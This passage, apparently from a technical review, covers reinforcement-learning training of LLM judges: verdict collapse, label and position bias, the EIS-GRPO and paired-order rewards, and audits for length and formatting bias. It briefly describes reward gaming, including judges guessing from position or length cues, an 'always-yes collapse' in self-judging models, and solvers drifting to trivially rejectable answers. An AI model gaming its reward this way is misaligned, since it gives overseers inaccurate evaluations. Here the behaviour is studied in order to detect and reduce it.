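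Tracking the share of each verdict during training gives an earlier warning and needs no gold labels. For example, a judge that is right on 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones would give a "correct" verdict 75% of the time on a balanced set. Its overall accuracy would be 65%, which would look respectable.

A loss of variety in the verdicts is harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues sampled four outputs per step and found that, particularly with the larger model, all four soon gave the same verdict, so training stalled after about 200 steps. They eased this by raising the cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.28, while keeping the cap on decreases at 0.2. Small groups make the problem worse. A judge that gives one verdict 90% of the time is unanimous in 66% of groups of four, compared with 43% of groups of eight.

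Splitting the unanimous groups by gold label helps distinguish a competent judge from a collapsed one. A competent judge is unanimous for "correct" on correct answers and for "incorrect" on incorrect ones, while a collapsed judge gives the same verdict on both. *Checking the Checkers* notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups whose outputs all earn the same reward. This filtering can undo the balancing because, if the judge is unanimous more often on one class, most of the remaining examples will come from the other.

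### What an even total can hide

A training set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers can still be imbalanced within parts of the data. If half the problems are easy, with 90% of their answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct, the labels are balanced overall. But a judge can earn an average reward of 0.90 without checking any answers, by outputting "correct" when a problem looks easy and "incorrect" otherwise.

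A step's position in the solution is probably a cue of this kind. Under Abs-Q, once none of the 16 continuations from a step recovers, the later steps will usually be labeled "incorrect" too. A judge could do fairly well by accepting early steps and rejecting late ones, even if the set has equal numbers of "correct" and "incorrect" labels. A developer can look for such cues by counting the labels separately for each source, difficulty level and step number.

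*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) balances the labels within each question. One model alternates between solving problems and judging its own solutions. It has no answer key, so it treats its most common answer to a question as correct and a rare one as incorrect, and it judges equal numbers of each. The model therefore can't use a question's difficulty to predict the label. In a comparison system without this balancing, the judge came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. That system also used a different training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, so the balancing may not explain the whole difference.

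A judge model can also come to favor one verdict for reasons unrelated to label counts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in models that judge their own answers, where the model can raise its reward by becoming more lenient instead of by answering better. *ProofVerifier* (2026) attributes a bias toward accepting proofs to the way GRPO averages over tokens. Each token in a short output gets a larger update, so training reinforces brief acceptances too strongly early on.

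Balancing the labels also doesn't control how hard the examples are. *$V_1$* (2026), which also trains a solver and a judge together, warns that the solver may drift towards empty or obviously wrong answers that the judge can reject for easy reward. It therefore trains the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

### Different base rates in use

A judge trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers will usually be used on an unequal mix. Suppose it classifies 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect answers correctly, and only 5% of the answers it sees are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones, along with 190 of the 950 right ones, so 40 of its 230 "incorrect" verdicts are right, or 17%. If half of the answers were wrong, 80% of its "incorrect" verdicts would be right.

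Base rates can shift this far within a single project. In the RecGPT work, human reviewers approved 30.0% of the product explanations written by an untuned model and 95.8% of those written by the tuned version. The same hypothetical judge's "incorrect" verdicts would be right 90% of the time for the untuned model and 15% of the time for the tuned one.

It seems safer to train a judge on balanced labels and adjust its decision threshold afterwards. With unbalanced labels, it can learn to give the more common label without checking for errors, which makes it little use for finding them. The proportion of each label is also likely to change in use. Favouring the more common label in uncertain cases is the right policy when the proportions are the same in training and in use, and overall accuracy is all that matters.

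A judge that outputs only a verdict has no threshold, but a developer can create one by sampling several verdicts. Yang, Guo and colleagues generate 16 critiques of each solution and use the share ending in "True" as a score. Where wrong answers are rare, a developer could require nearly all the critiques to end in "False" before rejecting an answer. How much this helps depends on whether the critiques contain different mistakes. When Xiong and colleagues took a majority vote over eight judgments, their judges' scores rose by only 1.3 to 2.2 points.

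## Testing and training for response order

Balanced labels don't penalise a pairwise judge that already favours one position, so a developer still has to test for this bias and may have to train against it.

### Running each pair twice

The basic test runs every pair in both orders. The judge is right both times on a share $c$ of the pairs, which is its consistent accuracy. It is wrong both times on a share $w$, and on the remaining share $f$, its flip rate, it prefers a different response after the swap. A flipped pair is right in exactly one order, so

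$$c + w + f = 1, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = c + \frac{f}{2}.$$

Average accuracy alone doesn't show how often a judge changes its verdict when the two responses are swapped, yet many published scores come from a single order. Whitehouse and colleagues follow common practice and score RewardBench and two other tests in one random order. They require the judge to be right in both orders only on two smaller tests, one of which is JudgeBench.

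Consistent accuracy can also mislead. As with the paired-order reward, a judge that picks responses by alphabetical order scores about 50%, twice the score of one that picks at random. The flip rate and average accuracy together show whether a judge has merely become more consistent in its guesses.

Accuracy in each order can show which position the judge favours, but only on some datasets. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the original order puts the better response first. Let $r_1$ be the judge's accuracy when the better response comes first and $r_2$ its accuracy when it comes second. If these rates are the same for all pairs, the gap between the two orders is

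$$(2p-1)(r_1-r_2).$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the gap is zero even for a judge that always outputs A. Computing $r_1$ and $r_2$ directly is safer, and the same two runs are enough to do it because every pair appears once with the better response first and once with it second.

Randomness can also change a verdict. To remove random variation, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, had four small judges pick the most likely token at every step. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. If a judge samples its outputs, a developer also needs to repeat pairs in the same order to separate the effect of order from random variation.

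A judge's score also depends on the prompt and the scoring script. In *J4R*, Xu and colleagues report that CompassJudger-7B had a consistent accuracy on JudgeBench of 34.4% with the benchmark's own scripts, 45.7% with their reimplementation and 49.1% with a different prompt. That range is wider than the gain from any training method described below, so only scores from the same setup are comparable.

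### How often judges flip

*J4R* plots the consistency of 11 judges on three tests of chat, long answers and summaries, and on JudgeBench, which tests reasoning. Consistency falls as the tests get harder and is very poor on JudgeBench. The paper also introduces a larger test, ReasoningJudgeBench, with 1,483 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. On this test, the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained with the verdict-match reward, flipped on 34% of pairs. GPT-4o flipped on 27%, OpenAI's o1 on 12%, and GPT-4.1-nano on 49%, which is about as often as a judge choosing at random.

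The paper interprets these flips as random guessing. They could also come from a steady preference for one position on pairs that are hard for the judge. Unlike random guessing, such a preference would produce a large difference between $r_1$ and $r_2$.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several judges with the responses in the original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random order for each pair. RRM-7B, the 7-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, showed an unusually large order effect. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check, it scored 75.8% in one fixed order and 29.6% in the other. On a similar test, IFBench, it scored 74.2% and 30.2%, although it was prompted to ignore order.

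In random order, RRM-7B scored 51.0% on PPE-IFEval, which would suggest a weak judge rather than a biased one. The formula above also shows that the 46.2-point gap was visible only because the dataset put the better response in one position more often than the other. Even for a judge that always chose the same position, a gap that large requires the better response to be in one position in at least 73% of pairs. On an evenly arranged dataset, RRM-7B would have scored about 53% in both orders.

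Across six tests, RRM-7B's scores varied by 22.1 points on average between the three arrangements. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 varied by 4.6 and 6.2 points. The group's own judge, Rubric-ARM, which writes a list of criteria before judging, varied by 1.3 points. Its developers credit this stability to shuffling the responses during reinforcement learning. But an earlier judge of the same design, which learned only by imitation, varied by 2.5 points, so shuffling during reinforcement learning can explain only a small part of the difference from RRM-7B. The paper doesn't report flip rates, and overall scores can stay stable when flips in opposite directions cancel out.

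### Random order and duplicated pairs

The simplest remedy is to randomize the order of the responses in each training pair. A developer can also include every pair twice, once in each order, as separate training examples. Whitehouse and colleagues compared both methods with two stronger ones. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs and tested them on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs drawn from benchmarks with checkable answers, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. In the table, "order 1" and "order 2" are the accuracies for the two response orders. For pointwise judges, the table reports ties instead of flips.

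| Judge (8 billion parameters) | PPE order 1 | PPE order 2 | JudgeBench order 1 | JudgeBench order 2 | PPE consistent accuracy | JudgeBench consistent accuracy | PPE flips or ties | JudgeBench flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 54.7 | 54.1 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 37.4 |
| Pairwise, one random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 32.9 |
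| Pairwise, both orders as separate examples | 59.2 | 58.4 | 63.1 | 51.4 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| Pairwise, paired-order reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 52.3 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise, before training | – | – | – | – | 42.9 | 46.3 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| Pointwise, trained | – | – | – | – | 53.8 | 57.7 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

The verdict-match reward with randomly ordered pairs cut the flip rate from 44.1% to 36.7% on PPE Correctness and from 37.4% to 32.9% on JudgeBench. In *J4R*, GRPO training on data with equal numbers of A and B labels cut CompassJudger-7B's flip rate from 31.1% to 26.6% on JudgeBench and from 31.4% to 24.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's judgments of the same training pairs, also with balanced labels, instead raised the flip rate to 37.1% on JudgeBench and 42.9% on ReasoningJudgeBench.

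These results count against the simplest worry about outcome-only training, that rewarding verdicts alone teaches judges to guess by position. When the response order was randomised or balanced, the reward made these judges less dependent on order. This fits the earlier calculation that, on balanced data, choosing by position gets less reward than using even weak evidence. Neither paper trained a judge on data where the better response usually came first, so the experiments don't show what would happen in that case.

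Training didn't remove the position bias either. On PPE Correctness, every pairwise judge scores nearly the same in both orders, although the judges change their verdicts on 29% to 44% of pairs when the order is swapped. The bias is clearer on JudgeBench, where the judge did 25 points better in order 1 before training, 11 points better in order 2 after training on randomly ordered pairs, and 12 points better in order 1 after training on both orders. The most natural explanation is that the judges came to favour different positions. Balanced data doesn't reward favouring one position over the other, so the direction may depend on chance.

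Including both orders as separate training examples had little effect on PPE Correctness, where the flip rate stayed the same and consistent accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The gain on JudgeBench was larger, at 5.4 points, but that amounts to only 19 pairs. The weak effect on the larger test is unsurprising, because the judge is rewarded separately for each order. A judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other therefore gets the same average reward as before.

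Model size made more difference than any of these changes to the pairwise training. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter judge on both orders as separate examples. Its verdict changed with the response order on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs, and its consistent accuracy was 61.2%.

### The paired-order reward in practice

The paired-order reward gives the judge credit only when it is right in both orders of a pair. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders in the same training batch so that a program could check them together. On PPE Correctness, the judge's flip rate fell from 36.8% with separate examples to 28.7%, and its consistent accuracy rose by 4.8 points. On JudgeBench, the flip rate fell by only 1.7 points.

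The judge still favoured one position on JudgeBench. Its verdict flipped on 26% of pairs, with about 19% judged correctly only in order 2 and 7% only in order 1. If the flips had been random, the two groups would have been about equal.

One weakness of this reward is that a judge that is right in only one order gets 0, the same as a judge that is wrong in both. A less strict version rewards each correct verdict and adds a bonus when both are correct. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, used one to train models that judge and improve responses to questions about images. A correct verdict earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, and if both verdicts are correct, the program adds 1 to the reward. A judge that always outputs A then earns +1 in one order and −1 in the other.

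The method also compares each reward with a running average from earlier batches, rather than with the mean of the current group. Unanimous outputs can therefore still get positive or negative advantages, so a judge that never varies its answer can still get a training signal. Averaged over seven test sets, the trained response models were between 3.3 and 8.1 points more accurate at judging than the models they started from. But the training also involved discussion between two models, and the main experiments don't test the bonus separately. The accuracy figures average over both orders, so they don't show whether flips became rarer.

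### Comparing outputs across orders

*J4R* keeps the ordinary verdict-match reward, with a small reward for correct formatting, and changes how GRPO calculates the advantages. Its method is called Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO, because it treats the two orders as equivalent versions of one question. The judge writes 16 outputs for each order. The algorithm compares every output with all 32, and also with the 16 from the same order, and adds the two results. For output $i$ in order $\ell$, with reward $R_{i,\ell}$, the advantage is

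$$\hat{A}_{i,\ell} = \frac{R_{i,\ell}-\mathrm{mean}(R_{\text{both}})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{\text{both}})} + \frac{R_{i,\ell}-\mathrm{mean}(R_{\ell})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{\ell})}.$$

The first fraction is the joint term, which the paper calls the global advantage. The second is the local term, which is the ordinary GRPO advantage for one response order.

Consider a judge that always says A, and ignore the formatting reward. In the order where A is the gold label, all 16 outputs earn 1. In the other order all 16 earn 0. Ordinary GRPO compares outputs only within an order, where every reward is the same, so it gives no signal. Across both orders the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The joint term is therefore

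$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=+1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1.$$

Training now makes "A" more likely in the first order and less likely in the second. These two updates cancel if the judge ignores the responses. Because the two prompts differ only in the order of the responses, the updates have a net effect only if the judge's output depends on that order.

The joint term gives a strongly biased judge some signal in every group, but that signal is weak even when its values are +1 and −1. If a judge says A with probability $q$, each such output changes the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to $1-q$, which is only 0.01 when $q$ is 99%. Training may therefore take a long time to remove the bias.

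When the judge is equally accurate in both orders, the two terms are equal, so adding them only doubles the advantage. The joint term matters when accuracy differs. Suppose 12 of 16 outputs are right in one order and 4 of 16 in the other. A right output then gets an advantage of +1.58 in the easier order and +2.73 in the harder one, so the largest advantages go to right verdicts that go against the judge's habit. A wrong output gets −2.73 in the easier order and −1.58 in the harder one.

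### Why the joint term fails alone

The researchers also trained a judge with the joint term alone, and it hardly improved. An appendix offers an explanation with an invented example. In the stronger order, 12 outputs earn 1.5 and 4 earn 1.0. In the weaker order, 4 outputs earn 1.0 and 12 earn 0. The advantages are:

| Output | Local term alone | Joint term alone | Sum (EIS-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
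| Stronger order, reward 1.5 | +0.577 | +1.044 | +1.621 |
| Stronger order, reward 1.0 | −1.732 | +0.285 | −1.447 |
| Weaker order, reward 1.0 | +1.732 | +0.285 | +2.017 |
| Weaker order, reward 0 | −0.577 | −1.234 | −1.811 |

(The paper misprints the joint term in the third row as 1.732, but its own sum of 2.017 requires 0.285.)

The outputs in the third row are the best that the judge produced in the weaker order, so training should reinforce them strongly. The joint term gives them only +0.285 because the judge produced better outputs in the other order. It also gives +0.285 to the worst outputs in the stronger order, so training reinforces outputs it should discourage. Adding the local term corrects both problems.

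The example shows how the joint term can misdirect training, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The example uses three reward levels, but if all outputs are well formatted, there are only two, and the joint term rewards every right verdict and penalises every wrong one. The judge should have learned something from that, even if slowly. The paper doesn't test the explanation directly.

### What EIS-GRPO gained

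*J4R* compares the methods on CompassJudger-7B, trained on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect responses to mathematics and reading-comprehension questions. "Duplicated" means that each pair appears in both orders as separate examples. The flip rates below are 100% minus the paper's consistency figures.

| Training | Relative training time | JudgeBench consistent accuracy | JudgeBench flip rate | ReasoningJudgeBench consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench flip rate |
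|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1 | 31.1 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 1 | 52.0 | 26.6 | 41.3 | 24.5 |
| GRPO, duplicated, 16 outputs per prompt | 1 | 51.1 | 24.0 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
| GRPO, duplicated, 32 outputs per prompt | 2 | 51.7 | 22.3 | 42.0 | 22.1 |
| Joint term alone | 1 | 49.1 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 31.4 |
| EIS-GRPO | 1 | 56.9 | 18.9 | 45.0 | 19.5 |

EIS-GRPO did best on every measure. It took no longer than training on balanced labels because it splits the same 32 outputs between the two orders. Duplication with 32 outputs for each version took twice as long and did worse.

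The lead over balanced labels is 17 pairs on JudgeBench and 55 on ReasoningJudgeBench. The larger test is better evidence, but the paper reports only one training run per method, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The method also seems to need large groups. On ReasoningJudgeBench its consistent accuracy was 40.9% with 16 outputs per pair, 40.7% with 24, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. With 16 outputs, the method was slightly worse than balanced labels with 32. A larger group takes longer to sample but doesn't need more graphics memory.

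Training on reasoning pairs lowered the judge's score from 83.3 to 77.8 on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 70.0 to 67.7 on a test of long answers. A weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved on both tests after the same training. The drops probably came more from the narrow training data than from how the training handled response order, so a developer who wants a general judge would need to mix in other kinds of pairs.

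### Consistent but wrong

When training removes a flip, the judge may have become right in both orders or wrong in both. If training resolved flips at random, half would go each way and average accuracy would stay the same. The published figures allow only a rough check of how much better than random the training did, because they show net changes and neither paper reports results for individual pairs.

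On PPE Correctness, the paired-order reward reduced flips by 8.1 points compared with training on both orders separately. Consistent accuracy rose by 4.8 points and consistently wrong judgments rose by 3.3, so 59% of the reduction in flips became correct judgments, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Even this may be too favorable to the paired-order reward. The two order accuracies for the judge trained on separate examples imply that it was right in exactly one order on 39.4% of pairs, more than its reported flip rate of 36.8%. Outputs without a readable verdict might explain the difference, if they counted as errors but not as flips. The accuracies also imply that, with the paired-order reward, the share of pairs judged right in exactly one order fell by 10.6 points, while the share judged right in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the share judged wrong in both rose by 5.8.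 Average accuracy fell slightly, from 58.8% to 58.3%, so on this test the paired-order reward made the judge more consistent but not more accurate.

The same calculation gives a somewhat better result for EIS-GRPO. On JudgeBench, the judge trained with EIS-GRPO flipped on 27 fewer pairs than the one trained on balanced labels, with 17 more right in both orders and 10 more wrong in both. On ReasoningJudgeBench, it flipped on 74 fewer, with 55 more right in both orders and 19 more wrong in both. Compared with the longer run on duplicated pairs, the number wrong in both orders also fell, by 6 on JudgeBench and 7 on ReasoningJudgeBench.

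Average accuracy still rose much less than consistent accuracy. EIS-GRPO training raised the judge's consistent accuracy by 7.7 points on JudgeBench and 7.4 on ReasoningJudgeBench. Average accuracy ($c + f/2$) rose from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Most of the gain in consistent accuracy therefore comes from pairs on which the judge used to flip and no longer does. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the trained judge's consistent accuracy is 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from always choosing the response that comes first alphabetically.

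A judge with a low flip rate can still be inaccurate. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained by preference optimisation on the same pairs as *J1*. Whitehouse and colleagues found that its 8-billion-parameter version flipped on 25.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, less than any of their own pairwise judges of that size. But its consistent accuracy was only 37.3%, so it was right on only about half of the pairs that it judged consistently. A judge can also become consistent by switching from position to another cue, such as length, that doesn't depend on response order.

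### Judging one response at a time

A pointwise judge has no order to exploit because it scores each response in a separate output. Whitehouse and colleagues trained theirs with the same preference pairs, so they needed no labelled scores. The judge gives each response a score from 0 to 10. The reward is 1 if the better response gets the higher score, and a judge that gives every response the same score gets no reward.

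The trained pointwise judge had a consistent accuracy of 53.8% on PPE Correctness, ten points above the best pairwise judge of its size. On JudgeBench it led by 12 points. Its drawback is that it produced ties, on 9.4% of pairs in PPE Correctness and 8.0% in JudgeBench. At 70 billion parameters the lead shrank to 3.8 points on PPE Correctness and disappeared on JudgeBench, though the pairwise judge at that size was trained without the paired-order reward.

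Consistent accuracy favours the pointwise judge, because it gives the pairwise judge no credit when its verdict flips with the response order, even though it was right in one order. If a coin toss settled every tie, the pointwise judge would be right on $53.8 + 9.4/2 = 58.5\%$ of PPE Correctness pairs, almost the same as the 58.3% average accuracy of the judge trained with the paired-order reward. On JudgeBench it would still lead, by 61.7% to 58.5%. The pointwise format removes order effects, but it didn't make the judge better at telling good responses from bad ones on PPE Correctness, the larger test.

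Pointwise judging also removes a way to detect unreliable verdicts. If a verdict changes when the responses are swapped, the developer can discard the pair or send it to a human. The pointwise judge preferred the wrong response on 36.8% of PPE Correctness pairs, with no disagreement between orders to flag them. The corresponding figure for the paired-order judge was 27.4%.

Pointwise judges did worse than pairwise judges on PPE Preference, a set of human preferences between chat responses. The 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge scored 54.9%, against 60.3% for a pairwise judge, and the 70-billion-parameter one scored 50.6%, against 66.3%. Much of this gap seems to come from ties. Averaging 32 sampled scores for each response makes ties rarer, and it raised the pointwise results to 60.1% and 65.1%. Pairwise judges that took a majority vote over 32 outputs reached 60.6% and 67.0%. Sampling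 therefore nearly closed the gap, but it took 32 times the computation of a single judgment.

For long lists of candidates, however, pointwise judging requires far fewer judgments. Scoring eight responses takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Developers can also train a judge on both formats. For a later version of *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairwise and pointwise tasks, and reported in their conference poster that it outperformed judges trained on either task alone.

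### The cost of checking, and predicting flips

Training doesn't eliminate flips, so a careful user of a pairwise judge still has to run important pairs in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Rubric-ARM does this when it uses its judge to train other models. For one kind of training, it keeps only pairs on which both orders agree. For another, it averages the two verdicts, so a response that wins in only one order gets half a point. A judge that always picked the first response would then give every response the same reward, which would neither improve nor harm the model being trained.

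Shaik and colleagues tested whether the first run could show which pairs need a second. They recorded each judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally, just before it wrote its verdict. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the verdict would flip. The four judges were general-purpose models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, prompted to judge. The test used 534 JudgeBench pairs.

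The judges flipped their verdicts on 31% to 50% of these pairs when the order was swapped. Verdicts that held after the swap were right 60% to 69% of the time, while the first verdict in a flipped pair was right only 47% to 51% of the time. A flip is therefore a good reason to distrust a verdict, and predicting flips would help identify doubtful verdicts without running the second order.

The researchers measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random pair that flips than to a random pair that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored between 0.62 and 0.85. For each judge, it did better than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the difference in response length and the verdict itself. Without further training, the probe scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons.

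These scores are good enough to rank pairs by risk but not to replace the second run. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest case on JudgeBench, the probe would rank a flipping pair below a stable one 38% of the time. The paper doesn't measure how many judgments a user would save at a given error rate. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. None of the four judges had been trained to judge with reinforcement learning, so a developer with such a judge would have to check that the probe works on it by running a sample of pairs in both orders.

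## Auditing preference pairs for length and style

Running each pair in both orders doesn't expose a judge that favours long answers, because the longer response is still longer after the swap. It also doesn't expose a preference for bold text, headings or bullet points, because the swap leaves each response's formatting unchanged.

A developer can't treat length as pure noise. Unlike a response's position in the pair, its length can affect its quality, because a longer answer may cover a step or an exception that the shorter one omits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes features like length as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another. The goal is a judge that prefers the longer response only when the extra text helps.

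### What the length rule earns

The first step of an audit is to run a short script, without a model, that picks the longer response in every training pair and calculates how often that choice matches the gold label. This rate is the average verdict-match reward that a judge would earn by always picking the longer response.

Suppose that picking the longer response is right on 65% of pairs. With balanced labels, a judge that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer would have to know 30% of the pairs to earn as much as one that always picks the longer response. The judge from the earlier table that knows 40% of pairs and picks the longer response on the rest would earn $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.65 = 0.79$ under either the verdict-match or the paired-order reward.

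Choosing by length alone can also be more accurate than using a weak judge. In Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments, the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge was right on about 54% of PPE Correctness pairs. If a length rule were right on 65% of equally difficult pairs, the judge would gain about 11 points by following that rule and ignoring the content.

A score far below 50% is just as much of a problem. If the rule is right on 35% of pairs, a judge can earn an average reward of 0.65 by always picking the shorter response. As with label counts, an overall score near 50% can hide opposite patterns, such as longer responses winning in chat and shorter ones in mathematics. The developer should therefore also score the rule separately for each source and type of task.

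Formatting needs the same check. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. A developer can test how accurately a rule based on each count picks the preferred response, then fit a small classifier to all the counts and test it on held-out pairs. The classifier can't check facts, so its accuracy roughly measures how much reward a judge model could earn from these surface features combined.

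A high score doesn't prove that a judge uses the rule. If the longer response is better in 65% of pairs, a perfect judge will pick it 65% of the time. The informative figure is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter response is better. A perfect judge scores 100% on those pairs, while the judge in the example, which falls back on length, scores 40%.

### Length and formatting bias in existing judges

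Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a test of 12 kinds of bias. They started with pairs of responses that humans had labelled. For length, they used Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash to shorten the better response and lengthen the worse one, with as few other changes as possible. For formatting, they used it to remove attractive layout from the better response and add it to the worse one. They kept only the pairs where a stronger Gemini model's judgment still matched the human label, which left 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting.

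Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Lower is better.

| Judge | Type | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | All 12 biases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | General, reasoning | 11.2 | 22.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, reasoning | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | General, reasoning | 30.5 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
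| Kimi-K2-Instruct | General | 13.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 41.2 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 36.2 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | Fine-tuned judge | 23.9 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned judge | 59.1 | 35.9 | 31.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned judge | 73.8 | 61.9 | 38.5 |
| Prometheus-7B | Fine-tuned judge | 51.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that length bias persists, that fine-tuned judges rely more on surface cues, and that reasoning models rely on them less. The table strongly supports the first conclusion, since nine of the ten judges are more sensitive to length than to the 12 biases on average.

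The other two conclusions are weaker for length. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini is more than twice as sensitive to length as Kimi-K2, which the researchers don't classify as a reasoning model. The fine-tuned judges are also much smaller than most of the general models. Among models of similar size, Selene is less sensitive to length than either Qwen model, though more sensitive to formatting. None of the four fine-tuned judges was trained with verdict-match reinforcement learning, so their results provide little evidence about judges that were.

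The sensitivity rate also overstates the harm to strong judges, because it doesn't count verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases, Claude-3.7-Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Auto-J lost 1,149 and gained 201, and its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.5%.

### Short correct answers against long wrong ones

A test that always makes the worse response longer can't distinguish an unbiased judge from one that prefers short answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of questions about images that tests for a length preference in either direction. Some pairs contain a short correct solution and a long wrong one, and others contain a long correct solution and a short wrong one.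 A third set pairs a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a long wrong solution.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last three rows show versions of Qwen3-VL-4B that the researchers trained as judges. "Crossed pairs" are extra training pairs that match short and long solutions in every combination.

| Judge | Bare correct, long wrong | Short correct, long wrong | Long correct, short wrong |
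|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3 | 61.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 33.5 | 79.4 |
| R1-Reward | 5.9 | 44.9 | 62.8 |
| Unified Reward | 5.2 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 4.2 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 3.5 | 76.9 | 40.3 |
| Fine-tuned on public pairs | 4.7 | 97.9 | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuned on public and crossed pairs | 25.8 | 96.6 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuned on public pairs, then reinforcement learning with crossed pairs | 32.4 | 80.3 | 41.9 |

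Length may not be the only cause of the very low scores in the first column. The researchers used bare answers for questions that every model they sampled had failed to solve. A judge that can't solve the question either may mistake the long wrong solution for a correct one. R1-Reward, a judge trained by reinforcement learning, still scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The other two columns separate length preference from ability more clearly. GPT-4.1 picked the longer response in about 73% of these pairs, while the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B picked the shorter one in about 68%. Fine-tuning Qwen on roughly 142,000 public preference pairs raised that rate to 96%. It also raised Qwen's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, an established test of such judges, from 61.8% to 75.9%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the stronger preference for shorter responses.

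All six models that the researchers fine-tuned on these public pairs moved towards favouring the shorter response, so the cause is probably in the data. The paper doesn't report how often the shorter response was better in each source, which the length rule would have measured.

### Whether verdict-match training changes length bias

Little direct evidence shows whether verdict-match training raises or lowers length bias. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary preference pairs, using a short imitation stage followed by GRPO. The model's average sensitivity to 12 types of bias fell from 26.9% to 20.7%. An imitation stage alone reduced it only to 26.4%, so GRPO probably accounts for most of the drop. But the researchers give no separate figure for length bias after training, and the average includes unrelated biases such as position and majority opinion.

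M-JudgeBench allows a rougher comparison. UnifiedReward-Think, a reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning, scores within five points of Unified Reward on all three length tests. The two judges may differ in other ways, but the scores show no sign of a large change in either direction.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, is better suited to the question. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, it has three versions of each response: a plain one, a longer one, and a longer one with Markdown formatting. Combining every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine pairings, which fall into three groups:

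- In the easy group, the better response is longer or more heavily formatted.
- In the normal group, both responses have the same style.
- In the hard group, the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted.

A judge that always prefers the more elaborate style would score 100% on the easy group, about 50% on the normal group and 0% on the hard group. If reinforcement learning made a judge rely less on style, the gap between its scores on the easy and hard groups should shrink.

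*RM-R1* reports that its 32-billion-parameter judge scored 76.3% on RM-Bench after imitation and 79.1% after reinforcement learning. This overall gain doesn't show how much the judge depends on style. An average of 79% could come from group scores of 90%, 80% and 67%, or from 80%, 79% and 78%, and the first judge would depend on style far more than the second.

### Matched lengths and counterexamples

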